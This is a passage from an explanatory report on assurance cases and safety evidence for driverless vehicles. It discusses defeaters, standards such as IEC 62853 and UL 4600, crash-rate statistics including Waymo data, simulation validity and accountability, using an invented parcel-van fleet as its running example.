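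Some of the evidence will belong to other companies. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes modular cases, in which a manufacturer builds its case on those of its suppliers. The van developer might assume that the side camera delivers a usable image within a tenth of a second, and the camera maker's case would have to support that figure. When the camera maker changes its software, both companies can see which assumption to check.

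### Defeaters and the doubt that remains

A defeater is a stated reason why part of the case might be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim without showing that it is false. Suppose the claim is that turning vans detect cyclists and wait. A road log that shows a van turning across the path of a cyclist towing a trailer is a rebutting defeater. If the testers made all 3,000 turns in dry daylight, that is an undercutting defeater, because the claim may still be true but report TR-114 gives little reason to believe it holds after dark.

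The developer could respond by repeating the tests at night and in rain, which would add new evidence and probably new sub-claims. It could also retrain the software on cyclists with trailers, or narrow the top claim, for example by stopping deliveries at dusk until the night tests are complete.

Some doubts will remain, because the testers cannot try every kind of bicycle and nobody can rule out that the city will remove the cycle lane. The company has to accept these doubts openly and should record who accepted each one and why. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that the finished case should list the changes or observations that require the operator to restrict the system or validate it again. For the vans, the list would include the removal of the cycle lane.

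### Claiming that the service will stay dependable

Everything in the table concerns version 5.2, which the developer will replace within a month. A claim about year five is a claim about the life cycle, as *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* argues, so it needs different evidence. The company supports its claim about the present van with track tests and simulations, and its claim about the future with records of release decisions, the results of emergency drills, its contract with the camera maker and proof that it can pay compensation. A record showing that the release manager rejected two faulty versions last year is stronger evidence than a written procedure allowing the manager to do so.

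Definitions of an assurance case differ in whether they mention time. The GSN standard, quoted in *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), defines an assurance case as an argument that a system will operate as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". IEC 62853 has almost the same wording but adds "and defined lifetime".

Annex B of IEC 62853 contains an example template for such a case. The annex is guidance, so a company can follow the standard without using it. The template has one overall argument and one for each of the four activities, spread over 18 diagrams. The top claim of the vans' case might be that the company's life cycle achieves open systems dependability, with one supporting claim for each activity.

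The TIGARS team worked through failure response for its imaginary parcel service. The top goal was for the service to achieve the standard's failure response process view. The supporting goals covered preparing a response, carrying it out when necessary, accounting for it to the people affected and improving the life cycle afterwards. The team rewrote the standard's abstract outcomes to fit the service, then coloured each goal to show how far the current design met it. Green meant that the design fully met the goal, and orange meant that it partly did. Yellow marked goals that the service might meet if the vehicle's makers followed other safety standards, and red marked goals that the design failed to meet or that the team could judge only later. When a goal was not met, the team recorded the reason where the evidence would have gone, so that readers could see the gap.

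Adelard's 2021 templates start from the vehicle instead. They cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a machine-learned sensor and adaptation over time. The adaptation template splits the claim about the future into claims about the changes and about the organisation that makes them. Bloomfield and colleagues compare two extremes of template, a legal form for a will, where somebody has already done the thinking and the user fills in the details, and a blank document that handles the routine formatting. They aim for a structure that still leaves the user to reason about the system. This seems right for the vans, because a form that anyone could complete without knowing the ring road would provide little evidence about the safety of cyclists on it.

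### The OSD Evidence Framework

A company that accepts the four activities still has to decide which documents would prove that it performs them. TIGARS proposed the Open Systems Dependability (OSD) Evidence Framework for this purpose. The framework would link each outcome in IEC 62853 to the processes in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 that achieve it, and then to the documents that those processes use and produce. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15289 describes these documents.

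One outcome in IEC 62853 is that the company has identified the key functions it must protect to keep the service going. For the vans, the relevant process might be the definition of system requirements, and the document would be the requirements specification. The specification would already list the key functions, and the framework would also require evidence that the list was right, such as a record of the fire service's review.

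The framework was meant to work with a formal model of the life cycle. The model is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place when set conditions hold. Each token represents a piece of work, such as a software version, together with the assurance that it meets the conditions of the place it has reached. For example, version 5.3 of the software could not move into operation until the developer had attached the required evidence and the responsible people had approved it. The company could produce an up-to-date argument at any time from the data attached to the tokens.

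The team was still planning the framework when TIGARS reported in early 2020. The life-cycle model advanced further. Kinoshita, Takeyama and Morita (2022), in *総合信頼性ライフサイクルモデルOSD-LCMの概要* ("Outline of the dependability life cycle model OSD-LCM"), gave each stage of a project a named person in charge and worked through an example with small electricity grids. But they left for future work selecting the relevant documents from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15289 and relating them to IEC 62853, which is the core of the Evidence Framework. No finished version appears to have come out since.

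*Formal assurance case Framework for Open systems dependability (FFO)*, by Okuno, Kinoshita and colleagues, describes an earlier tool from the same research group, a framework for writing assurance cases in a formal language, and includes case studies of automotive and disaster management systems. The paper shows that such work is feasible, but the parcel company would still have to map outcomes to documents itself.

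### UL 4600, AMLAS and SACE

UL 4600 puts the safety case at the centre of a driverless vehicle's development. The developer must write a case that addresses many topics, including risk assessment, interaction with other road users, the driving software, maintenance and the vehicle's whole life cycle. The standard grades its prompts from mandatory to recommended, and a developer that omits some of the stronger ones must explain why. An assessor independent of the case's authors then examines it.

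UL 4600 does not set a maximum number of injuries or a minimum number of test miles, nor does it require a particular sensor. Two parcel companies could both conform while accepting different risks to cyclists, provided that each justified its limit. Bloomfield and colleagues see the standard as part of a wider trend towards setting objectives without prescribing how to meet them. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but it relies heavily on the assessor's judgement.

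Loba and colleagues cite a comparison in which UL 4600 leads a company to build its product on the safety case, while a reader of ISO 26262 could treat the case as something to finish just before deployment. They add that ISO 26262 allows engineers to repeat earlier work, so the problem is partly how companies read the standard.

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method developed by researchers at York, gives engineers a way to argue that a neural network will recognise a cyclist. Neither the list of topics nor the assessor provides one. AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the engineers produce evidence and use it to fill in part of a GSN argument. For the vans' cyclist detector, they would have to turn "notice cyclists in time" into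 a required detection rate at a given distance, then show that the training data included cyclists at dusk, in rain and partly hidden behind parked cars.

Chen and colleagues point out three limits of AMLAS. Its evidence is difficult and expensive to produce, engineers have to do most of the work by hand, and it focuses on development. It supports monitoring after deployment but does not fully cover systems that learn or adapt while running.

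York's other method, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), covers the whole vehicle. Engineers describe the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, decide how the vehicle must behave to stay safe, and argue that the design achieves this. They must also consider what happens when the vehicle leaves that operating context. A van may detect every cyclist, as an AMLAS argument would claim, and still endanger cyclists by stopping in the cycle lane. That hazard comes from the van's behaviour, so engineers need a method like SACE to find it.

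A company can also design its vans to rely less on the neural network. TIGARS concluded in 2020 that the available techniques were not mature enough to support claims about the behaviour of machine-learned components, and recommended safety monitors. A monitor is a simpler system that intervenes when the complex one approaches an unsafe state. In the vans, a basic radar could block any turn while an object is alongside. The assurance case would then need to show that the monitor detects the danger and acts in time, and that blocking the turn is itself safe. It would also need to address shared causes of failure, such as road salt covering both the camera and the radar.

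### How Assurance 2.0 deals with doubt

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 as an extension of CAE. It keeps the five blocks and side claims, and makes the search for defeaters a regular part of the work. Engineers collect reasons to trust the system and also try to eliminate reasons to doubt it. They may write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

Assurance 2.0 also borrows from confirmation theory, the study of how evidence supports or undermines a hypothesis. An engineer asks how likely a test result would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. For example, a van waiting for a cyclist in dark clothing on a wet evening is stronger evidence that its detector works than the van waiting for a dummy in bright sunlight, which even a poor detector would probably spot.

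The goal is "indefeasible confidence", which Chen and colleagues explain as meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement that the system is safe. That standard is demanding even for one version of the van in one city. It is hard to see how anyone could meet it for a service whose software, streets and suppliers will change in unknown ways. The company could perhaps meet it for a narrower claim, such as that the vans will stop whenever they lose contact with the control centre.

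Chen and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 had no standard way of breaking down the top claim, so writers could easily leave something out. In 2025 they proposed one for self-driving vehicles and applied it to an end-to-end system, in which a single AI model turns sensor data into driving commands. Such a system suits their approach because engineers cannot easily divide the argument between perception and planning components.

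They divide the work into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. Each phase has its own stages, and at each stage the writer considers six factors from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. For the period after the vans are deployed, the writer might consider under "people" how remote operators are trained, and under "measurement" whether the company would notice a failing sensor. The writer enters claims, evidence and defeaters in spreadsheets, which software can turn into diagrams.

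The paper presents the framework as a way to find a complete set of safety arguments. The six factors should catch many omissions, but no list of headings can guarantee that someone will think of the cyclist with a trailer. One author works for Wayve, a self-driving technology company, so the work has a practical basis but is not an outside test of the method.

### The Nimrod Review and confirmation bias

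In September 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a very hot air duct, which is what destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems handed over its part of the work with many hazards still unresolved, and QinetiQ did not properly challenge it.

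The main objection to assurance cases is that this could happen to any of them. People tend to notice evidence for what they already believe and overlook evidence against it, which is called confirmation bias. The GSN standard defines an assurance case as a "compelling" argument, which encourages the writer to persuade. Writers also have financial and legal reasons to persuade. The parcel company cannot start deliveries until someone accepts the case, and Loba and colleagues name avoiding liability as a key reason for writing one. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) warns that cases become "self-righteous" when companies assess themselves or when no regulations exist.

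Supporters of assurance cases reply that defeaters counter this bias, because the writer has to record reasons for doubt and answer them. But a team that believes in its vans may list only the doubts it can easily dismiss, and outsiders are more likely to find the ones that are hard to answer. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops on defeaters with people from the defence ministry and Dstl, as well as experts on autonomous systems from the United States and Germany. For the vans, the cycling group and the fire service would be obvious people to invite.

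UL 4600 requires an independent assessor to challenge the assurance case. The Nimrod Review shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough. The assessor needs the raw test logs as well as the finished case, enough time to read them, and a contract that pays the same whatever the verdict. It also helps if the assessor can refuse approval without losing next year's work.

The Haddon-Cave review proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand, rather than abolishing them. It found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. On this evidence, the objection is right about how cases go wrong, but it is a better argument for changing who writes and checks them than for giving them up. A bad case is still harmful, because people stop looking for a danger when they think somebody has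 already examined it.

### Whether assurance cases improve safety

Many industries have adopted safety cases, but there is little empirical evidence about their benefits. *Ethical Assurance* describes the evidence on outcomes as inconclusive.

The effect of safety cases on major accidents is difficult to study because such accidents are rare. Suppose that safety cases halve the number of major accidents in an industry, from an average of two a decade to one. If accidents happen independently, there is still about a 39% chance that a country with safety cases will have at least as many accidents in a given decade as an otherwise identical country without them. Countries also differ in other ways, and governments often introduce safety cases after a disaster, along with new inspectors and stricter rules. If accidents then fall, nobody can easily tell which reform was responsible.

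The gaps that the TIGARS team found in its parcel service count as a benefit of writing the case, although an ordinary design review might have found some of them too. *ACCESS* (2024) cites a study in which practitioners mostly used manual methods to check whether their evidence was complete and how changes affected the case. It also notes that a change in any of the engineering documents behind a case may invalidate the case. The vans get a new version of their software every month, so a team that checks everything by hand could still be reviewing the case for version 5.2 when version 5.4 goes into use.

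The parcel company can collect better evidence about its own case. After each collision, investigators could look up the cause in the version of the case in force that day. They might find that the company had identified the cause and accepted the risk, that it had relied on a false claim, or that nobody had thought of the cause. If most collisions over several years have causes that the case doesn't mention, the company has good reason to change how it writes the case and whom it asks for defeaters.

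## Testing whether the evidence is strong enough

Evidence in an assurance case can be accurate and relevant but still too weak to support its claim, as with the 3,000 successful turns in report TR-114. Once a fleet is in service, the best evidence is usually its record on the road, and fairly simple statistics show how strong a claim a given number of miles can support. The stakeholders' agreement on acceptable risk sets the limits to test against.

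### What miles without an event can prove

Suppose the vans have r fatal crashes per mile on average, at a steady rate, and that one crash does not make another more likely. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is

P(no fatal crash in n miles) = e^(−rn)

If the vans have in fact driven n miles without one, a high value of r is hard to believe, because it would have made that record very unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any value of r that gives the record less than a 5% chance. The boundary lies where e^(−rn) = 0.05, which means that rn is about 3, so

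95% upper limit on r ≈ 3/n

The vans drive 10 million miles a year, so a year without a fatal crash puts the upper limit on their rate at 30 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency, reports 36,297 fatal crashes over 3,294 billion miles, or 1.10 per 100 million. The vans' rate could still be 27 times the national one.

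The same formula gives the mileage needed to show that the vans do better than a benchmark. A benchmark of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the American rate in 2024, requires 250 million miles, or 25 years of driving by the whole fleet. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10 for 2025, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026. As the death rate falls, the vans need more miles to show that they do better.

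| Benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without an event | Fleet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million | 25 |
| Deaths, 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 272 million | 27 |
| Deaths, first half of 2026 (estimate) | 1.02 | 294 million | 29 |
| Fatal crashes, 2024 | 1.10 | 272 million | 27 |
| Drivers in fatal crashes, 2024 | about 1.7 | about 175 million | 17 |

The last row is the fairest comparison because it gives the rate per driver, and the parcel company counts only its own vans and their miles. Waymo illustrates the difference with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. NHTSA reports that 11,367 drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 were over the alcohol limit, 20% of all drivers in those crashes. That implies about 57,000 drivers in total, or 1.7 per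 100 million miles.

Even 17 years is too long to wait, because the developer would replace the software about 200 times in that period. A fleet safer than the benchmark could also fail the test. Vans twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of covering the required distance without a fatal crash, and vans ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. One fatal crash, whoever caused it, raises the required mileage by almost 60%.

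Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND made this argument well known in 2016. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Showing that vehicles were 20% safer than human drivers, while allowing for some deaths, would take about 5 billion miles. They concluded that developers cannot "simply drive their way to safety" and that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years. Waymo's fleet has since accumulated miles much faster, reaching 271.3 million without a human driver by June 2026.

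Mileage is much more informative about common events. In the invented case, human-driven vans would injure 20 people a year and the driverless vans injure 12. If the driverless vans were no safer, they would injure 12 or fewer people in only about 4% of years, so one year of data is fairly good evidence that they are safer. For cyclist injuries, 7.5 million miles without one would be enough to support the agreed limit of four per 10 million miles.

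The monthly updates partly undermine this. Each version of the software drives about 830,000 miles, and even if it injures no cyclists, the upper limit on its injury rate is 36 per 10 million miles, nine times the agreed figure. Miles from earlier versions count only in part, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a cautious way of combining them with new ones.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

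Unlike the rule of 3/n, Bayesian inference takes account of what the engineers learned before the vans went on the road. An assessor begins with a degree of confidence in a claim, called the prior, and updates it as evidence arrives. Here, 95% confidence means that the assessor considers the claim 95% likely to be true, whereas in the earlier calculation it meant that a worse fleet would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record.

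Bayesian inference usually requires the assessor to give a probability to every possible crash rate. Few people can justify such a detailed prior, and the answer depends heavily on it when the vans have had no fatal crashes. Lorenzo Strigini, Bev Littlewood, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits it. Earlier uses of the method included nuclear protection systems.

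Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to road vehicles. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the vans meet an engineering goal, a rate of at most ε fatal crashes per mile. The company wants to claim a less demanding rate, p. After n miles without a fatal crash, the assessor's confidence in p is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

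The formula comes from the worst case. If the vans meet the goal, the worst case is that they only just meet it, because a clean record is then the weakest evidence in their favour. If they miss the goal, the worst case is a rate only slightly above p, because those vans are the hardest to tell from ones that meet it.

For the parcel company, let p be 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and let ε be ten times lower. The assessor is 90% confident that the vans meet the goal, so the odds in their favour start at 9 to 1. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean record has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. It does so after 69 million miles, when e^(−εn) is 0.92 and e^(−pn) is 0.44:

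(0.9 × 0.92) / (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44) ≈ 0.95

That would take the fleet seven years instead of 25. Zhao and colleagues also get 69 million miles, using RAND's figure for human drivers and a goal 100 times better. The result therefore depends heavily on θ and little on the choice of goal.

| Prior confidence θ | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Confidence after 69 million miles |
|---|---|---|
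| 0.95 | none | 98% |
| 0.9 | 69 million | 95% |
| 0.7 | 194 million | 83% |
| 0.5 | 273 million | 68% |
| 0.1 | 476 million | 19% |

An assessor whose prior confidence θ is 0.95 needs no road evidence to reach 95% confidence. For one who starts at 0.9, the 69 million miles add only five percentage points. If the company uses 0.9 when its evidence justifies only 0.5, it will announce 95% confidence when it has grounds for only 68%. The method guards against hidden assumptions about the shape of the prior, but it does not test whether θ is right.

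Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ mainly on history. The assessor would estimate the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of serious faults after long use, then lower it somewhat in case the history is unreliable. They expect the strongest support to come from simple safety monitors that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as the radar that blocks a van's turn. But that radar does not stop a van from running a red light, so it cannot justify 90% confidence about fatal crashes of every kind. A new company would also struggle to find enough comparable fleets with long records. For the vans, a θ of 0.5 seems easier to defend than 0.9, and at 0.5 the method requires slightly more miles than the simple rule.

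A fatal crash raises the required mileage far more under this method than under the simple rule. Vans that meet the goal might be so safe that a fatal crash would be nearly impossible, so the worst-case reading of a crash is that the vans have missed the goal. If the assessor allows for rates as low as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, as Zhao and colleagues do, one crash raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.4 billion. They defend such results as being in the interest of public safety. A company would probably prefer another method after its first fatal crash, which is a good reason to choose the method in advance.

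With this method, no mileage will support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor never expressed any belief about rates below ε. The least favourable prior also depends on the quantity of interest, so an assessor who finds the worst case for the average crash rate and reuses it to calculate confidence in a limit on that rate will get an answer that is too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues also reject the popular shortcut of projecting the falling number of times safety drivers take over from the software. They consider such trends useful for planning but not for deciding whether a vehicle is safe.

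*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that assessors who try to use poorly detailed logs conservatively may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The radar can fail by blocking a safe turn or by allowing a dangerous one, for instance, and a log may record only that it failed. In the paper's example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. Telling the two kinds of failure apart takes work, because when the monitor intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, and analysts have to reconstruct it from the data recorded beforehand.

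A company that cannot wait for 69 million miles can expose fewer people to the risk. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for staged deployment, in which a fleet starts small and grows as safe operation raises the assessor's confidence. The parcel company might begin with ten vans, which would still pose a risk but a much smaller one, and use the method to decide how many miles they must cover before it adds more.

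### The crash record of a large driverless fleet

Waymo publishes the largest comparison of a driverless fleet with human drivers. Its data hub covers 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts every crash in which one of its cars made contact with something, regardless of fault, unless the car was parked in a valid space.

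The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For crashes with any reported injury, it also raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police. It makes no such correction for crashes involving airbag deployment or serious injury, which probably makes the comparison less favourable to Waymo.

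| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (84 to 97%) |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% (74 to 94%) |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its own crash rates. They treat the human benchmark as exact, so they cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not error in the benchmark.

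Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. The serious-injury row is based on three crashes, and Waymo marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time. Two more serious-injury crashes would still leave a reduction of 91%. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in them.

An independent study found a smaller but still substantial reduction. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. They counted only crashes serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo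 and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction is 68%, with a range of about 60% to 76% due to chance variation in the 64 crashes.

The results differed by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, Waymo's rate was 4% above the human rate. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in crashes with a reported injury. Both results can be correct, because IIHS included crashes that damaged only property and its data end 18 months earlier. The difference does show how much the estimates depend on the choice of outcome and benchmark. Waymo's injury rate is fairly similar in all five areas, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. An error in the San Francisco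 benchmark would therefore change the overall result considerably.

### Objections to the human benchmark

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and many old cars. A critic can fairly say that a robotaxi should do better than a sober driver in a modern car. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It can partly answer the objection about old cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, it had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles of all ages and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

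The reply is less helpful to the parcel company, whose vans replace professional drivers. Waymo says there are no public data covering a wide range of outcomes for taxi and ride-hailing drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco as a benchmark, but it had only about a million driverless miles from Waymo. The parcel company can make a better comparison than either, because it has its own drivers' record on the same routes at the same hours.

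Robotaxis also often drive without passengers, so fewer people are at risk in a crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measures this effect using the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. Among comparably severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. The figure for driverless cars carrying passengers was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone.

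Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good reply, because empty cars may make each crash less harmful but cannot explain such a large drop in crashes that set off an airbag. The parcel company's vans carry nobody, so total injuries would fall even if the vans drove no better than people do. The company should judge their driving by injuries to people outside the van.

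Differences in reporting distort comparisons between human drivers and robotaxis in both directions. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies have had to report even minor scrapes. In Jang's data, only the driverless car needed a tow truck after 791 crashes, and the other vehicle did after 159. Operators call a tow truck whenever a car can't resume driving by itself, so towing is a poor sign of a serious crash. The companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. Almost half the crashes for which a company had named a police agency looked too minor to report, because the description did not mention the police.

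IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drive. The IIHS president said that driverless cars are safer "on a limited scale" but that the data are not good enough for monitoring a large expansion. This seems fair, since the evidence for Waymo is strong but cannot support a claim about another developer's vans.

Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software, including some no longer in use. Waymo replies that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that recent versions account for most of the mileage because its fleet has grown so fast. It adds that the hub cannot show whether a new release is safe enough, and that its safety case serves that purpose. The hub can still show whether past safety cases led to good decisions.

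The type of crash can be more useful to an engineer than the total. Waymo's smallest improvement is in rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. Jang finds that in severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, while human drivers do both equally often. The cars may rarely hit anyone from behind, or they may brake abruptly and surprise the driver following them. Jang found no signs of abrupt braking, but the test was indirect. The parcel company could check its own vans by recording how hard they brake when a vehicle or cyclist is close behind.

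### When simulation counts as evidence

Simulation can expose a driving system to more danger than any fleet would meet on the road. Waymo has not driven enough miles to make a statistical claim about fatal crashes, so it reconstructed real ones from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how realistically the simulation models the other people on the road.

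Simulation can show that a system is unsafe more easily than it can show that a system is safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Even a simulator with large errors could show that this system was not ready. But to show that a system has fewer than two fatal crashes in 100 million miles, a simulator has to model very rare situations accurately.

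*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) argues that assessors need an unbiased estimate of the overall crash rate as well as results from a set of standard scenarios. Engineers can estimate that rate with importance sampling, in which they simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then give those results proportionately less weight.

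The vans meet cyclists at junctions two million times a year. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, or 200 a year, a parked lorry hides the cyclist until the last moment. The developer simulates 100,000 of these encounters and the van hits the cyclist in 50, a probability of 0.05%. That implies 0.1 collisions a year. Simulating ordinary traffic would take a billion encounters to produce as many hidden cyclists. But if lorries hide one cyclist in 1,000, the true figure is one collision a year. The developer cannot find this mistake by simulation, because the frequency has to come from records of real streets.

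*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* describes other problems with testing. The TIGARS team tested an automated golf cart in a virtual environment and on rollers in a laboratory. The virtual environment ran too slowly for its simulated laser scanner, so the team used only a narrow part of the scanner's view. The virtual environment's timing also varied between runs, so the same test could give different results. If an engineer changed the software and repeated a test, nobody could be sure that the change had caused any difference in the results.

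In the laboratory, the team put a printed picture of a car in front of the cart, and the software often classified it as a bed. The cart also braked when an object was at a safe distance, and its scanner missed some obstacles in the camera's blind spot. Neither the misclassification nor the missed obstacles had appeared in the virtual environment. The team concluded that even when test results are as expected, it may be unclear whether to trust them. The tests date from 2020 and used modest equipment, but the lesson to use more than one kind of test still applies.

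The parcel company's assurance case would therefore need a side claim that the simulator is accurate enough for this use, supported by its own evidence. The developer could start by running each simulation several times to check that the results repeat. It could then recreate 200 turns from the test track in the simulator, covering different speeds, light and weather. For each turn, it should compare the simulated and real results for the distance at which the van first detects the cyclist, the moment it brakes and the gap that remains. Checking only whether the van waited is too easy a test, because the simulated van and the real one may both wait for different reasons.

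Predicting new data is a harder test for the simulator. Before the start of a month, the developer could use it to predict how many times the vans will pass within a metre of a cyclist while turning. If it predicts 40 and the vans record 43, confidence in the simulator should rise. If they record 400, the developer should stop using the simulator as evidence about cyclists until someone has found out why the numbers differ so much.

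Assessors should never count simulated miles as road miles in the formulas. Zhao and colleagues treat successful simulation as a reason to raise θ, the assessor's confidence before seeing the road evidence. Doubt about the simulator limits how far θ can rise. If there is a 20% chance that the simulator leaves out an important cause of fatal crashes, more simulated miles do not reduce that doubt. For example, a simulator without bicycle trailers may predict close passes very accurately but will never show a van hitting a trailer.

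## Assigning accountability before anything fails

Good evidence can make a collision unlikely, but a fleet that drives 10 million miles a year will still have some collisions. Under IEC 62853, the parties prepare for them through accountability achievement. IEC defines accountability as being "answerable for decisions and activities" to an organisation's governing bodies, to legal authorities and to stakeholders, including society in general. Accountability takes particular effort in an open system because nobody has effective central control.

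For each agreement, the parties state in advance who must answer for a breach, to whom, and what explanation and remedy they owe. IEC expects this to encourage everyone to keep the agreement and to ensure a remedy when somebody doesn't. Ensuring a remedy requires funding. If the developer of the vans' software goes bankrupt in year four, its promise to compensate cyclists is worthless in year five unless an insurer has taken on the same obligation.

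The parcel company's list might begin like this:

| Breach | Who answers, and to whom | Evidence to keep | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A van turns across a cyclist's path and injures the cyclist | Software developer, to the cyclist and the regulator | Sensor recordings, decision log, software version | Compensation through the fleet's insurer; no turns at similar junctions until the developer has fixed the fault |
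| A stopped van blocks a fire engine for longer than the agreed limit | Parcel company, to the fire service | Times of the stop, the call for help and the recovery | An agreed payment and a new recovery plan for that district |
| A van goes out with its brake inspection overdue | Parcel company, to the regulator | Maintenance records | Withdrawal of the van and a check of the whole fleet |
| The camera maker changes its software without notice | Camera maker, to the developer | Software version in each camera, notices sent | Return to the old version; payment for new tests |
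| The vans injure more than four cyclists in 10 million miles | Parcel company, to the cycling group and the regulator | Injuries and mileage for each software version | A published explanation and limits on turning until the cause is clear |

After an accident, the explanation depends on who is asking. A cyclist injured by an autonomous van needs a plain account of what the van did and whether it could do it again. The regulator needs the logs behind that account and the names of the people who approved the software.

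The last breach on the list can happen when nobody is at fault. If the vans' true rate were exactly four injured cyclists per 10 million miles, chance alone would produce five or more in 37% of years. It makes sense to demand an explanation and some caution then, and to consider penalties only if investigators find that somebody did something wrong.

### The roles in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act

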